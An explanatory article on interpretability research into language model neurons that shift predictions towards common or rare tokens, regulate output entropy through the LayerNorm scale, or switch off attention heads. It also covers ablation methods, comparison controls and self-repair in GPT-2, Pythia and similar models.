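# Neurons that shift language models towards common or rare tokens and switch off attention heads

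## How a single neuron can reach the next-token prediction

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that build this prediction in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the network's running state. Many of the neurons that researchers have interpreted respond to something specific, such as a single word or a comma. But some affect the prediction as a whole, by raising or lowering the probabilities of entire groups of words, moving the prediction towards or away from how often each word occurs overall, making the probabilities more or less even, or making another component of the network contribute almost nothing.

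These neurons interest researchers largely because of calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives matches how often it is right. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that large language models are fairly well calibrated on question-answering tasks, and ask whether particular components of a model help regulate its confidence. Most of the experiments so far used small open models released between 2019 and 2024, chiefly GPT-2 and Pythia, with some work on Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA 2. The numbers below come from those models and may not hold for the much larger systems in use today.

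### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, including separate ones for "on" with and without a space before it. Researchers usually place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text.

For each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium. It starts as a representation of the token and its position, then passes through 12 layers in the smaller model or 24 in the larger one. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) describes each GPT-2 layer as an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and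 every block's output, so a researcher can remove one neuron's contribution and see what changes.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block contains several attention heads (12 in GPT-2 Small). A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at the current position and every earlier position. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The head converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix.

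A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. Instead, heads often place almost all their attention on the BOS token. This nearly switches them off, because the value there is the same for every prompt and is usually small. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one GPT-2 Medium model, the median head's output for BOS had a norm (length) 19.4 times smaller than its average for other tokens.

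The MLP block handles one position at a time. Its formula is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalised residual stream, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, b_in and b_out are learned biases, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one entry of the hidden vector σ(W_in x + b_in). The value of that entry is the neuron's activation. The matching column of W_out holds its output weights, the direction in the residual stream along which the neuron writes. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer and so 36,864 in total. Researchers label them by layer and index, counting layers from zero, so that 11.2378 is a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

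Multiplying out the formula shows that an MLP block adds one term per neuron to the stream, the neuron's activation times its output weights, plus a constant. The output weights are fixed after training, so only the activation varies with the text. In GPT-2 and Pythia, σ is the GeLU function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and never falls below about −0.17. A neuron in these models can therefore move the stream far in the direction of its output weights but only slightly in the opposite direction.

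After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a prediction:

p = softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x))

LayerNorm (layer normalisation) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, called the LayerNorm scale. A tiny constant ε keeps the division stable when the deviation is near zero. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the result into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving probabilities that sum to one. LLaMA 2 uses a variant, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but still divides by a scale that depends on the whole vector.

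The experiments use three further quantities. The cross-entropy loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next; training lowers its average. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 (in natural-log units) when all 50,257 tokens are equally likely. The unigram distribution is how often each token occurs in a corpus, regardless of context. It is the best prediction a model can make without using the preceding text.

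### The routes open to a neuron

Take a single neuron with activation n and output weights w, and let r be everything else in the final residual stream, so that x = r + n w. Researchers normally centre the weights first, which removes the mean that LayerNorm would subtract anyway, and fold LayerNorm's learned gain and offset into the unembedding. Apart from a constant that comes from the offset, the logits are then

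logits = (W_U r + n W_U w) / s, with s = √(Var(r + n w) + ε)

In the numerator, the activation adds a multiple of W_U w, a list with one entry per vocabulary token. In the denominator, it changes s, which divides every logit. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the entries of W_U w matter.

If a few entries of W_U w are far above or below the rest, the neuron changes the logits of particular tokens. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by e (about 2.7) against any token whose logit is unchanged. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) splits the neuron's contribution to a token's logit into a static score, the token's entry in W_U w, and a dynamic coefficient, the neuron's activation on the current text.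 The static scores can be computed without running the model. In one of the paper's GPT-2 examples, "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" are among the tokens with the highest static scores.

The entries of W_U w can also follow a pattern across the entire vocabulary, most importantly token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues define a frequency direction as the logarithm of each token's unigram probability minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. Adding α times this vector to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its unigram frequency to the power α, and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one token is a thousand times more frequent than another, α = 0.1 roughly doubles the ratio of its probability to the other's, while α = −0.1 favors the rarer token by the same factor.

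Whether favouring common tokens brings the output closer to the unigram distribution depends on where the output started. If a model already gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies, a push towards rare tokens brings the output closer. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 410M that works this way.

The LayerNorm scale offers a less obvious route. Imagine a neuron with long output weights that point in a direction W_U almost ignores, so that all the entries of W_U w are close to zero. Such directions exist in the models that Stolfo and colleagues examined, and together they form the effective null space of the unembedding. Above the line, this neuron does next to nothing. But its output still counts towards the variance of the residual stream:

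Var(r + n w) = Var(r) + 2n Cov(r, w) + n² Var(w)

If w is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, the middle term is zero and a stronger activation makes s larger. If w points against the rest of the stream, a moderate activation makes s smaller. All logits shrink or grow together, much as they do when a user changes the sampling temperature, and their order stays the same apart from small effects of the constant offset.

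In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Doubling the scale halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token stays the same, but entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if the top token was right, and falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if the last token was right. A neuron that enlarges the scale therefore raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong, which is the main reason to suspect a link with calibration.

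The routes described so far all act in the final formula, and the remaining one goes through a later attention head. A neuron's output stays in the residual stream, from which the heads in later layers compute their queries. If the neuron's output weights w align with the direction that makes a head's query match the BOS key, activating the neuron raises that head's score for BOS. Gurnee and colleagues search for such neurons by computing the dot product of W_Q w with the BOS key, where W_Q is the matrix that produces the query.

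Suppose a head splits its attention evenly, half on BOS and half on other tokens, and a neuron raises the BOS score by 2 while leaving the other scores alone. The weight on BOS rises to 0.88, and the other tokens now share 0.12 instead of 0.5, in the same proportions as before. Since the BOS value vector is small, the head's output shrinks, and the prediction loses most of what the head would have added. The effect on the probabilities depends on the head.

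In GPT-2's last layer, the attention block comes before the MLP block, so no attention head receives a final-layer neuron's output, and neurons that switch heads off must be in an earlier layer. A final-layer neuron can change particular logits, shift logits along the frequency direction or alter the final LayerNorm scale. It affects only the prediction at its own position, because only attention carries information between positions.

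Earlier neurons can also use the other routes, since their output usually remains in the residual stream to the end. They are harder to study because every later block may read that output and change its own output in response, so W_U w only approximates their effect. Stolfo and colleagues restricted their analysis to the final layer for this reason.

Few neurons will use only one route. For example, a neuron with a long output weight vector that favours a handful of tokens also enlarges the scale. To separate the routes, researchers ablate a neuron (replace its activation with a reference value). They then compare the total effect with the direct effect that remains when they hold one route fixed.

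### Who described which neurons

Researchers were reading MLP outputs as changes to a vocabulary distribution before the classes of neuron described here were identified. Geva and colleagues argued in 2022 that MLP blocks build predictions mainly by promoting tokens and much less by eliminating them. A year later, Katz and Belinkov built a tool that draws a GPT-2 forward pass as a graph, and found neurons that were active on every input. They called them regularization neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues later summarised as having high norm and little interaction with the unembedding. Nobody connected these neurons with entropy until 2024, when Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2 that another group had trained from different random starting weights. Besides entropy neurons, they described neurons that deactivate attention heads, and they amended the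 claim about promotion after finding that late MLP blocks also suppress tokens. Stolfo and colleagues then explained how entropy neurons work through the LayerNorm scale, found examples in models of up to 7 billion parameters and introduced token frequency neurons. In 2025, three papers studied rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) coined the term "rare token neurons", while *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) and *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) examined how these neurons are spread across the final layer.

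| Class | What it changes | Where it sits | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens | Increasingly common after the middle of the network | Geva and colleagues for promotion in general; Gurnee and colleagues for the class |
| Suppression neuron | Lowers the logits of a coherent set of tokens | Mostly the last layers | Gurnee and colleagues |
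| Partition neuron | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Later layers | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Entropy neuron | The LayerNorm scale, and with it the spread of the output | Mainly the final layer | Katz and Belinkov as an unexplained oddity; Gurnee and colleagues; Stolfo and colleagues for the mechanism |
| Token frequency neuron | Logits along the frequency direction | Final layer | Stolfo and colleagues |
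| Rare-token neuron | The loss on rare tokens, by any route and in either direction | Final layer | Liu and colleagues |
| Attention deactivation neuron | How much a later head attends to BOS | Any layer with a head after it | Gurnee and colleagues |

For token frequency neurons and rare-token neurons, "final layer" in the location column means only that researchers looked there. The formula doesn't prevent an earlier neuron from writing along the frequency direction or having a large effect on rare tokens. The architecture does, however, restrict where attention deactivation neurons can be. The examples that Gurnee and colleagues show in GPT-2 Medium come from layers 4 to 20, and the model's last layer is layer 23.

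Token frequency neurons are defined by how they act, and rare-token neurons by how much they affect the loss on rare tokens. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of their names and partly because Liu and colleagues present their work as an extension of the work by Stolfo and colleagues and use the same ablation method. A neuron counts as a token frequency neuron if much of its effect disappears when a researcher holds the logits fixed along the frequency direction. To find rare-token neurons, Liu and colleagues replace each neuron's activation with its average, measure the absolute change in loss on rare tokens and select the neurons with the largest changes. Because the absolute value discards the sign, the group includes neurons that boost rare tokens and neurons that suppress them.

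A neuron can therefore belong to one class without belonging to the other. A neuron that promotes a few rare chemical terms could rank high for rare tokens without acting along the frequency direction. So could an entropy neuron, because a change of scale affects the loss on nearly every token. A neuron might also act almost purely along the frequency direction but too weakly to stand out in the ranking. A single neuron may well belong to both classes, but a high rank for rare tokens is not enough to show this without a test of the frequency direction.

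## Choosing an ablation and a comparison group

A neuron's output weights suggest what it could do to a prediction. To find out what it does, researchers run the model on some text, change the neuron's activation and measure how the prediction changes. For a neuron in the final layer this takes little computation, because the new residual stream follows directly from the old one:

x′ = x + (n′ − n) w

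Here n′ is the replacement activation, and the other symbols are as before. The researcher then applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to x′. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the researcher must also rerun the later layers.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the activation to 0 | What happens when the neuron writes nothing |
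| Mean ablation | Sets the activation to its average over a reference text | How much the variation in the activation matters |
| Clipped mean ablation | Lowers the activation to its average wherever it is higher | What the neuron does when it is unusually active |
| Resample ablation | Substitutes a value from unrelated text | What the model loses without information about the current text |
| Fixed activation | Sets the activation to a series of chosen values | What the neuron can do at each value |
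| Path ablation | Removes the neuron's contribution from the input of one attention head | What the neuron does to that head |
| BOS ablation | Makes a head attend only to the BOS token | Which later neurons depend on the head |

### The replacement value

Zero ablation is the simplest choice, and it works well for a neuron that stays near zero unless it detects something. But zero is an unusual value for some neurons, such as the always-active ones that Katz and Belinkov found in GPT-2. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the variation and a constant contribution of about 5w, which was present throughout training. We can then learn little from the resulting damage about what the neuron does on any particular text.

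Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose that each neuron has a default activation, usually zero. They argue that ablation does harm both by removing information and by pushing the residual stream towards values that rarely occur naturally. They tested several replacement values on randomly chosen entries of the vectors inside attention heads. With half of these entries ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at guessing the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when they used each entry's most common value, to 49.7% with the mean and to 48.0% with zero. Values taken from random or generated text lowered it to between 17.9% and 27.0%. In an image model, the first three methods did not differ significantly. The results show that some of the damage in an ablation study can come from the replacement value, but the ranking may not carry over to MLP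 neurons, which they did not test.

Zero ablation has another drawback, which is that it can lower the LayerNorm scale. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated an attention head in the last layer of Pythia 160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had most helped the correct prediction. The scale fell on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. A smaller scale enlarges every logit, and zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed. Holding the scale fixed can't be the only test for an entropy neuron, because it removes the effect under study.

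Stolfo and colleagues mostly use mean ablation:

x′ = x + (n̄ − n) w

where n̄ is the neuron's mean activation. This keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only the variation. The result depends on which text supplies the mean. Stolfo and colleagues averaged over web text, while Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, averaged over their own test prompts. If a neuron is much more active on the test prompts than on ordinary text, a mean from ordinary text removes the whole increase, but a mean from the prompts leaves most of it in place.

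Mean ablation also raises the activation wherever it was below the mean. If a neuron has an activation of 0 on 90 tokens and 10 on another 10 tokens, its mean is 1. Mean ablation lowers the activation by 9 on those 10 tokens and raises it by 1 on the other 90. Clipped mean ablation doesn't change the activation on those 90, which makes it the better test of what high activations do, but it misses any effect of activations below the mean.

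Fixing the activation at chosen values gives more control. Gurnee and colleagues set entropy neurons to a range of activations and recorded the LayerNorm scale, the entropy and the loss at each one. A large value can make a weak effect visible, but it can also create an effect that never occurs in practice. In the variance formula given earlier, the term n² Var(w) grows with the square of the activation, so a large enough activation makes almost any neuron enlarge the scale. Gurnee and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't establish that the model uses these neurons as a general mechanism for uncertainty, and they saw cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy. To learn what a neuron does on ordinary text, a researcher has to start from the activations that occur there.

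### Testing a single connection

Gurnee and colleagues used path ablation to study neurons that act on attention heads. They deleted the neuron's contribution from the input of one head at the current position, while every other component still received the full residual stream. They then measured the head's attention to BOS and the norm of its output. They used only tokens from the second half of each context, because results from short contexts could be misleading.

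Path ablation isolates one neuron's effect on one head. It does not test whether the change in the head affects the prediction. That requires another run in which the head's altered output reaches the later layers. Deleting the neuron's contribution is also zero ablation along that path, so the earlier caution about neurons with a high average activation still applies.

Stolfo and colleagues used BOS ablation to study influence in the other direction, from heads to final-layer neurons. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current text and predict the token that followed it. They forced a head to put all its attention on the first token (BOS) and recorded how the neuron's activation changed. The ablation removes both the specific token the head would have copied and any general signal that the text is repeating. To separate the two, they also replaced the head's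 output with its average over repeated text, which keeps the general signal but discards the specific token. If a neuron's activation falls under BOS ablation but stays high with the average output, the neuron depends mainly on the general signal.

### Total and direct effects

An ablation can change the output by several routes at once. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using definitions from causal analysis. The total effect is the change in the output when all later components respond to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their values from the original run. The indirect effect is the change that passes through those other components.

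For final-layer neurons, Stolfo and colleagues hold either the LayerNorm scale or the logits along the frequency direction fixed during the ablation. A much smaller effect suggests that the neuron acts through the fixed quantity. But the difference between the total effect and the direct effect that remains is not always a share of the total, because a neuron can act through routes that oppose each other. For example, if an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 through particular logits and lowers it by 0.2 through the scale, the total effect is 0.1, but the direct effect with the scale held fixed is 0.3.

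### Signed and absolute changes in loss

Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 90 tokens and lowers it by 0.9 on each of 10 others. The increases and decreases both total 9, so the signed mean change is 0, while the mean absolute change is 18/100, or 0.18. A researcher who looked only at the signed mean would conclude that the neuron does nothing, although ablating it changes the loss on every token. The absolute mean measures the size of the neuron's effect, but not whether the model does better or worse with it.

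Mean ablation makes this kind of cancellation likely. The neuron described above, with an activation of 0 on 90 tokens and 10 on the other 10, produces exactly these numbers if each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the loss on every token. More generally, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the activation on a given token. For small changes, mean ablation changes the loss on that token by about g(n̄ − n). Averaged over the tokens that supplied n̄, this comes to

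mean change in loss ≈ −Cov(n, g)

A neuron with the same slope on every token therefore has a signed mean of about zero, however strong its effect is. The signed mean is positive when the neuron tends to be more active on tokens where extra activation lowers the loss, and negative when it tends to be more active where extra activation raises it. The absolute mean instead measures how strongly the neuron acts.

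Stolfo and colleagues define total and direct effects using absolute changes, which suits a search for influential neurons. Showing that a neuron improves the model also requires signed changes, preferably split by whether the model's original prediction was right.

### Comparison neurons and the amount of text

An absolute effect can't be negative, and ablating almost any neuron changes the loss a little, so a value of 0.18 is hard to interpret without the values for other neurons. These comparison neurons should come from the same layer, since an earlier neuron has more routes to the output. Ablating them should also move the residual stream about as far. Mean ablation moves it by |n̄ − n| times the norm of w, so a good match has an output weight vector with a similar norm and an activation that varies about as much.

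Published comparisons are looser than this. Gurnee and colleagues compared their entropy neurons with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, after excluding the 10% with the longest weights and the 10% whose effect on the logits varied least. Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 random ones. Both comparisons show that the entropy neurons are unusual, but entropy neurons in GPT-2 have long output weights, so a difference in total effect could partly reflect length. Comparing the total and direct effects of the same neuron, as Stolfo and colleagues also did, reduces this problem. The bias can also run the other way, since Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have shorter output weights than the other neurons in their layer.

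When researchers ablate several neurons together, the controls should be sets of the same size. Tighidet and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked which country Paris is the capital of. They counted how often ablating the entropy neurons changed whether the answer came from the prompt, from training or from neither, and did the same for 100 random sets of other neurons, each as large as the set of entropy neurons. The entropy neurons had a larger effect than about 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, 92.5% in Pythia 1.4B and 91% in Mistral 7B. In Mistral, roughly one random set in eleven had at least as large an effect, so the evidence that the entropy neurons are special in that model is weak.

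Head ablations also need controls. For BOS ablation, Stolfo and colleagues chose six control heads from layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 Small, the same layers as the induction heads. Like the induction heads, the control heads gave BOS more than 0.6 of their attention on average, but they did little induction. Without this match, a control head might seem unimportant only because it already attended to BOS almost all the time.

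The amount of text limits which effects a researcher can detect. To measure total and direct effects, Stolfo and colleagues used 100 sequences of 256 tokens for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, 50 for GPT-2 Medium and Phi-2, and 30 for LLaMA 2 7B and Gemma 2B. That makes 25,600 tokens for each of the first two models and 7,680 for each of the last two. A neuron that is active on one token in a thousand would be active about 26 times in the larger sample and about 8 times in the smaller one. Neighbouring tokens also share a context, so 256 tokens from one document carry less information than 256 from separate documents, and error estimates should treat the sequence as the unit. Researchers who pick neurons for their large effects should measure those effects again on fresh text, since some of the neurons will have ranked high by chance.

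### When later components compensate

Ablating an important component can have only a small effect, because later layers can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the model's top token. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering that token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Self-repair was weak for the very last layers, which have few layers after them to compensate.

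Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. The LayerNorm scale alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, which they treat as a rough indication. Much of the rest came from neurons in the final MLP layer that had been partly cancelling the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and causes a neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

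Different neurons compensated on different text. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with suppression neurons, which would explain why a neuron compensates only when certain tokens are likely.

These experiments ablated heads and layers, so they don't measure how strongly models compensate for the loss of one neuron, but they do show where compensation can occur. Only the LayerNorm scale can respond to the ablation of a final-layer neuron, whereas every later layer can respond to the ablation of an attention deactivation neuron. In the second case, a researcher should record the head's attention and output norm as well as the final loss. Gurnee and colleagues also found many neurons with near-duplicates in the same model. Removing one of these neurons may change little, even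 if nothing else responds, when a duplicate already has the same effect. Ablating the whole group is then a better test.

Compensation may also differ between GPT-2 and newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without an ablation. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. Ablating a component in the early or middle layers of Llama 3 could therefore trigger a response in the next layer that would not occur in GPT-2.

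## Finding neurons that promote or suppress groups of tokens

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so a researcher who wants to ablate a few must first choose which ones. The researcher can shortlist neurons that raise or lower particular tokens' logits using the weights alone, by computing W_U w, which gives a neuron's effect on every token's logit, and looking for neurons whose effects have an unusual distribution across tokens.

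### Preparing the weights

The raw matrices need some tidying first. Before the unembedding, the final LayerNorm multiplies each entry of the normalised vector x̂ by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset b. Both operations are linear, so the logits are

W_U (γ ⊙ x̂ + b) = W_U diag(γ) x̂ + W_U b

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The researcher replaces W_U with W_U diag(γ), which is called folding, and sets the last term aside because it is the same for every text. Folding matters when the gains differ. If an entry of the residual stream has a gain near zero, a neuron that writes mainly to that entry barely affects the logits, but the unfolded W_U could make it look important.

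Gurnee and colleagues centre a neuron's output weights w and also subtract the mean row of W_U from every row. The subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the entries of W_U w average zero, so a positive entry means that the neuron raises a token's logit relative to the average. LLaMA 2 uses RMSNorm, which does not remove the mean, so a researcher should centre only the unembedding in that model.

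To compare neurons, Gurnee and colleagues use the cosine similarity between w and each token's row of W_U instead of the dot product. This divides out the length of both vectors, so a neuron doesn't stand out just because its w is long, or a token just because its row is long. The dot product is still the right quantity for calculating how far a logit moves.

### Reading the shape of the distribution

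For a neuron with no special relation to the vocabulary, the effects on all the tokens form roughly a bell curve around zero. Two statistics pick out neurons that depart from this:

skewness = E[((z − μ)/σ)³]

excess kurtosis = E[((z − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3

Here z is the neuron's effect on a token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these effects over the vocabulary. Cubing preserves the sign, so skewness is positive when the most extreme effects are increases and negative when they are decreases. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, so a token ten standard deviations from the mean counts 10,000 times as much as a token one standard deviation away. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. High kurtosis therefore means that a neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and negligibly on the rest (*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, 2026).

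The table shows these statistics for invented neurons in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The effects in every row include random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Pattern added to the random variation | Excess kurtosis | Skewness | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 100 tokens raised by 1 | 13.7 | 1.5 | 0.012 |
| 100 tokens lowered by 1 | 13.7 | −1.5 | 0.012 |
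| Half the vocabulary raised by 0.3, half lowered by 0.3 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.100 |
| One token raised by 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

If a neuron raises the logits of 100 tokens, its effects across the vocabulary have high kurtosis and positive skew, which identifies it as a prediction neuron. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a group, so the kurtosis is still high but the skew is negative. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in half, which produces no outliers, so it can't be found by high kurtosis, but its variance is ten times larger. A neuron that raises one small group of tokens and lowers another of the same size fits none of these labels, because it has high kurtosis and a skew of about zero.

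Kurtosis is also poor at detecting neurons that promote a single token. In the last row, the neuron raises one token by ten standard deviations, but its kurtosis is only 0.2. The effect would have to be nearly three times as large to bring the kurtosis above 10. Looking directly at each neuron's highest-scoring tokens works better.

To find what the affected tokens have in common, which kurtosis doesn't measure, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests based on properties such as whether a token contains a digit or is in capitals. Each test splits the tokens into two groups by one property and measures how much lower the variance in the neuron's effects is within the groups than across all tokens. For the invented neuron that raises 100 tokens, a test that picked out exactly those tokens would reduce the variance by about 17%.

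### Results from five copies of GPT-2 Medium

Gurnee and colleagues applied these methods to five GPT-2 Medium models that differ only in their random starting weights. They first looked for universal neurons, which activate on the same inputs in every model. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, using activations on 100 million tokens. Because some neuron will always correlate fairly well by chance, they subtracted a baseline, the correlation after randomly rotating each layer's activations. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) had correlations more than 0.5 above this baseline. The share was 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

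In the later layers, almost all of these universal neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. One prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually stand for years, and a suppression neuron lowers them. Another suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of all other tokens, which favours starting a new word over continuing the current one.

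Universal neurons in late layers also seem fairly stable during training. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed universal neurons from one training checkpoint to the next and found that those in the early and especially the late layers were more likely to remain universal than those in the middle layers.

### Where the neurons sit

Gurnee and colleagues then computed skew and kurtosis for every neuron in the five models, universal or not. Prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle of the network, but at the very end suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them. This pattern was very similar across the five models.

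GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. This could have distorted the result, because a neuron that writes information about the current token might look as if it were predicting that token. Pythia uses separate matrices, and Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

We should be more cautious about interpreting the scarcity of prediction neurons in early layers, because W_U w leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. An early neuron could promote years by activating later neurons that promote them, and its own projection might not show this. The depth pattern shows where neurons directly promote or suppress groups of output tokens, but not necessarily where the model begins to form its prediction.

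Lad, Lee and colleagues extended the count to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They propose that models work in four overlapping stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of the text. Around the middle, prediction neurons begin to turn these features into candidate tokens. In the last layers, suppression neurons remove what is no longer needed, a stage Lad and colleagues call residual sharpening.

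Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These intermediate predictions approached the final one fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common. The density of prediction neurons peaked at about 85% of the model's depth and fell in the last 10%, but the predictions kept moving towards the final output, in some models even faster than before. Something other than prediction neurons must therefore help move the predictions near the end, and suppression neurons are an obvious candidate because their number rises sharply there.

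Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating layers at about 80 to 90% of the depth improved benchmark results. These results fit the idea of a sharpening stage but don't show that suppression neurons cause the sharpening. A repeated block also contains prediction neurons and attention heads, and promoting the same tokens twice would also concentrate probability on the most likely ones. Ablating only the suppression neurons in the last layers and measuring the entropy would test their role directly.

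*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons at different depths in models that run a block of layers several times. In most of these models, the neurons were mainly in the coda, the final layers that run only once, but in one model, Ouro, they were in the repeated block.

### Why suppression neurons activate before the tokens they suppress

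Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons were far more active when the next token belonged to the group they suppress. For instance, the neuron that lowers the logits of years activated most when the next token was a year. This looks like a mistake, since the neuron makes the correct token less likely.

Their explanation is that the neuron activates when a year is plausible but not certain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a year comes next 40% of the time in 2% of contexts, such as after "in the summer of", and 0.1% of the time in all others. A neuron active in exactly those 2% of contexts would be active at 89% of the positions where a year comes next, and at only 1.2% of the others. But whenever it is active, the next token is still more likely not to be a year.

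Suppression can then be useful. If the rest of the network gives years a total probability of 60% in these contexts, lowering all their logits by about 0.8 brings the total down to the correct 40%. This reduces the average loss, although the loss rises in the cases where a year follows.

However, this observation doesn't establish that the neuron responds to uncertainty, because a neuron that became more active as a year became more likely would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, a researcher could ablate the neuron, record the probability that the model then gives to years, and plot the neuron's normal activation against this probability. A peak at middling probabilities would support the uncertainty explanation, while a steady rise would suggest that the neuron suppresses years in general, even when a year is almost certain.

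Gurnee and colleagues go further and suggest that the neurons work as an ensemble. They found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kinds of token, and propose that each one gives an imperfect estimate of whether, say, a year comes next. Added together, the estimates would be more reliable than any single one. How much more reliable depends on whether the neurons make the same mistakes. If k estimates each have an error variance of σ² and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

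σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ten neurons, the variance falls to 10% of its single-neuron value if their errors are independent, but only to 55% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream, which is a good reason to expect some shared errors. Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure the correlation.

They compared the weights of neurons that seem to duplicate each other and found that very few are literal copies. That counts against pure redundancy and is what we would expect from an ensemble. But they note that we would also expect it if the neurons share one common feature and differ in the rarer features they respond to.

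Lad and colleagues tested the idea with the ending "-ing". They took 24-token contexts, half of which finished with a token ending in "-ing", and trained linear classifiers to predict whether the last token had this ending from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons at the token before. The best individual neurons were suppression neurons, which predicted the ending about as well as the model did. Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and occasionally better than the model.

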